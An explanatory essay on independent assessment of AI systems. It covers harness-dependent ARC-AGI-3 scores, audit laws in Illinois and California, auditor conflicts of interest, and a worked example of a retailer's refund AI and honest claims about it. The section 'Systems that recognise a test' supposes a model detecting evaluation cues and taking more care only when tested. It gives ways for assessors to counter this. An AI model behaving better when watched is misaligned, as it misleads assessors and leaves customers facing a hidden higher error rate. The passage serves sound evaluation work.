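Astra's 62.7% can be compared with other models' scores because ARC Prize gives every company's model the same minimal set-up. OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% with that set-up, so Astra's score was about eight times as high. Many people instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which makes the gain look almost thirteenfold. TNW acknowledged in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage had made this mistake.

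The 99.9% is evidence of what Astra can do in these games with OpenAI's features switched on, so it is the more useful figure for a customer who will run the model that way. OpenAI had made this case two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in the official set-up, which discarded its reasoning after every move, and 38.3% when OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old messages instead of deleting them. OpenAI recommends relying on tests that match real use, which is good advice for a buyer. But if every company chose its own set-up, nobody could tell how much of a difference in scores came from the models.

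The 99.9% is also the best of six results. ARC Prize runs each setting only once, so the gap between 99.9% and 98.6% could be chance. Chance may also explain why Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with low reasoning in the standard set-up, but one run of each isn't enough to tell. The opening of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives only the 99.9% and describes the benchmark as saturated.

The score reflects how efficiently the model plays compared with people, so neither figure is a success rate in the refund desk's sense, and 99.9% doesn't mean one failure in 1,000 games. ARC Prize based its human baseline on about 500 members of the public, taking the median number of actions among those who completed each level. In the run that scored 98.6%, Astra needed fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels. This shows that Astra was more efficient than typical untrained people who finished,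 in games with fixed rules. ARC Prize cautions that the games lack the complexity of the real world.

Because ARC Prize publishes its protocol, outsiders can also notice when a test departs from it. Its policy caps the cost of a run at $10,000, yet its published costs for Astra range from $17,332 to $49,791. ARC Prize doesn't explain the excess in either document. Exceeding the cap doesn't make the scores wrong, but a careful assessor would record its reason for making an exception.

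### Testing, auditing and certifying

People often use "independent assessment" to describe three kinds of work. Some assessors, such as METR and ARC Prize, test systems directly. Others audit the developer's evidence or certify a management process. Each kind would confirm something different about the refund desk.

An assessor can test the system by running the claims through it and counting the errors. This can confirm a failure rate for one version on one set of cases.

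An assessor that audits the evidence checks the retailer's own test. It can establish that the plan was written before the results came in, that the logs are complete and that the arithmetic is right. It can also regrade a sample. If it regrades 300 of the decisions that the retailer marked as correct and finds no mistakes, the 3/*n* rule implies that up to 1% of those marks could still be wrong, which would be more than 200 undetected errors among 23,718 decisions. A sample that size can't confirm that the system misdirected only one payment. To do that, the assessor would have to compare every payment with the original purchase. Utah's review of the data that Doctronic reports is an audit of this kind, and it would also have difficulty detecting anything the files leave out.

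An assessor that certifies a management process checks whether the retailer has sensible procedures and follows them. For example, someone must be responsible for the error budget, and staff must practise shutting the system down. This certification is useful because a test result soon goes out of date and good procedures may catch later faults, but it doesn't establish a failure rate. A retailer could follow every procedure while its system got 6% of claims wrong, if its own target allowed 6%.

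### What the new laws require

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require yearly independent audits of the largest AI developers, through SB 315. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies this requirement to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. From January 2028, each must hire an outside auditor every year to report whether it has substantially complied with the Act's rules on safety frameworks, describe any material deviation and assess its internal controls. According to the law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), earlier laws in California and New York require developers to publish similar information but not to have it audited.

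The Act sets no reliability target, such as a limit on how often a model may fail. It defines a catastrophic risk as one of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This definition determines which harms the developer must plan for. The developer sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and the audit rules don't require a comparison with human performance. An auditor could therefore truthfully report full compliance by a developer whose thresholds were lax. The retailer would also learn nothing about refunds from the audit, even if its supplier passed every year.

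California approved two laws on assessors in September 2026. One creates a public register of AI auditors, and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives its official digest. From January 2029, anyone who sells or carries out an audit covered by the law must be registered. Auditors must give the client a signed report, and the state can remove those who break the rules. The law regulates auditors without specifying what they should find, so the digest contains no failure rate or human baseline.

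The other law, SB 813, covers "independent verification organizations", outside bodies that the state recognises as expert. It establishes how they can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, according to the technology news site CIO Dive. A California State Assembly committee analysis, written before the final amendments, also covers assessments against an "advanced safety standard", which could contain a failure rate or require a human baseline. Without such a standard, an assessor can check only whether a system complies with state law.

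For now, these laws don't give a retailer a number to adopt, so it has to choose its own target and margin and then ask an assessor to test them.

It is also somewhat unclear who will do the audits in Illinois. The Act tells auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, object that the law describes a profession that does not exist. Their objection is strongest for judgements about whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. Counting wrong refunds is easier, since statisticians already know how to design the test and an experienced refund auditor can grade the decisions.

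### Who pays the assessor

A developer covered by the Illinois Act chooses and pays its auditor. The Act forbids either party to have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. But the developer hires an auditor each year, so one that wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. California's AB 1405 bars auditors from seeking a job with a client during an audit, and from accepting work where a business or personal interest would be likely to affect their judgement. An earlier draft would also have banned them from joining the client for 12 months after the audit. The final digest mentions no waiting period, so an auditor could apparently finish a favourable report and then negotiate a job with the client.

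ARC Prize accepts donations from AI companies whose models it tests. It discloses them, and staff or board members with shares in a company, or a past or pending job there, take no part in decisions about testing it. These rules address individuals' conflicts of interest better than they address the organisation's need for money. The safeguard is stronger when someone other than the company being tested chooses the assessor, as Utah's licensing board will choose the physician who oversees reviews at Nolla. The retailer could come close to this by letting a consumer group pick from a list of qualified assessors, and by paying the full fee before the test begins.

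### What the assessor can't see

Independent auditors can do little without access to the developer's materials. In Illinois, the public gets a redacted report, while auditors have a right to all materials reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer may still make them read sensitive documents on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking. These limits can protect trade secrets and public safety, but they also make it harder to check a calculation later.

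With Astra, part of the system was hidden from the assessor too. In the set-up that scored 99.9%, the software passed the model's reasoning from one request to the next in a form ARC Prize couldn't read. ARC Prize could confirm the score but couldn't use that reasoning to check how the model chose its moves. At the refund desk, an assessor with the same restriction could count wrong decisions but might not find out that 40 of them came from one misread word in the policy.

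Companies also have reasons to avoid putting bad findings in writing. Cooley warns clients that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits, and suggests reviewing the role of legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers confidential. Even without an auditor, none of the three safety reports that Reed and colleagues examined gave a sample question, full details of how the company had drawn out the model's abilities, or specific results that would have overturned its conclusions. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro also omitted human scores. When Reed and colleagues added them, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest, although the experts had faced a harder version of one test.

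### Too little time

Reed and colleagues note that testing before a release sometimes takes place under severe time pressure. Suppose the retailer gives its assessor one week. Ten auditors who each grade 60 decisions a day would get through 3,000, less than half of the 6,160 needed to compare the system with the staff. If they graded only the system's decisions and found no misdirected payments, they could claim only that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000, which is five times the limit. The assessor should then report that weaker claim or ask for more time.

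### Systems that recognise a test

All of this assumes that the system behaves the same way in the test as in use. An AI model may notice signs that it is being tested, such as dates from last year or a customer who never replies, and may then take more care. Suppose the refund system gets 1% of claims wrong when it recognises a test and 4% when it doesn't. If it recognises 80% of the test claims, the assessor will measure an error rate of 1.6% (0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 4%), while customers will face a rate of 4%. Testing more claims of the same kind would make the measurement more precise but wouldn't correct this difference.

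The assessor can make the test harder to recognize by updating the dates on old claims and mixing them into the live queue while clerks still approve every decision. It should also return after the staff have left and grade a random sample of real decisions. If the true error rate were 4%, a sample of 1,000 decisions would contain about 40 errors, giving a 95% interval of about 2.9% to 5.4%. That is far enough above 1.6% to show a change, though a different mix of claims might be the cause. To check this, the assessor could run the same live claims through the system again under the old test conditions.

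### A claim the retailer could publish

Suppose an invented assessor, Harbour Testing, carries out the registered plan and the system passes. The retailer could then publish this:

> In November 2026, Harbour Testing tested version 4.2 of our refund system, with its bank-account check switched on. It drew a random sample of the English-language claims on card purchases that we received between October 2025 and September 2026. The system decided 23,718 claims and passed another 1,514 (6%) to staff. It sent money or personal data to the wrong person once. With 95% confidence, its rate of such failures on claims like these is below 1 in 5,000. On the first 3,080 claims it decided, it made 65 ordinary errors (2.1%), and our staff had made 62 (2.0%). The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.4 points better than staff to 0.6 points worse, within the one-point margin we registered before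 the test. We paid Harbour Testing a fixed fee in advance. The test did not cover deliberate fraud.

The interval takes into account that the system and the staff got 32 of the same claims wrong.

Almost every part of this shorter version, which a marketing department might prefer, goes beyond the evidence: "Independent experts have certified that our AI refund agent is safer and more accurate than humans, with 99.99% reliability on every claim."

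| Words | Why the test doesn't support them |
|---|---|
| "Independent experts" | Readers can't check the independence of an assessor with no name, or learn that the retailer paid it |
| "have certified" | Harbour Testing measured one version's errors; it didn't approve the retailer's procedures or promise anything about future performance |
| "our AI refund agent" | The result covers version 4.2 with the bank-account check, and the supplier may since have replaced the model |
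| "safer" | The test compared misdirected payments with a fixed limit, not with the staff's rate on the same 23,718 claims |
| "more accurate" | The system made three more ordinary errors than the staff, and the test could show only that it wasn't worse by a full point |
| "than humans" | The baseline was one retailer's staff, working under their usual conditions |
| "99.99% reliability" | This counts only the single misdirected payment; with ordinary errors included, the system was right about 97.9% of the time |
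| "on every claim" | The test left out other languages and payment methods, and the system passed 6% of claims to staff |

If the advertisement has room for only one sentence, the retailer could write: "In an outside test of version 4.2 on English-language card claims, our system got 2.1% wrong and our staff got 2.0% wrong." It should link to the full statement, which includes the misdirected payment and the 6% of claims that still needed a person.
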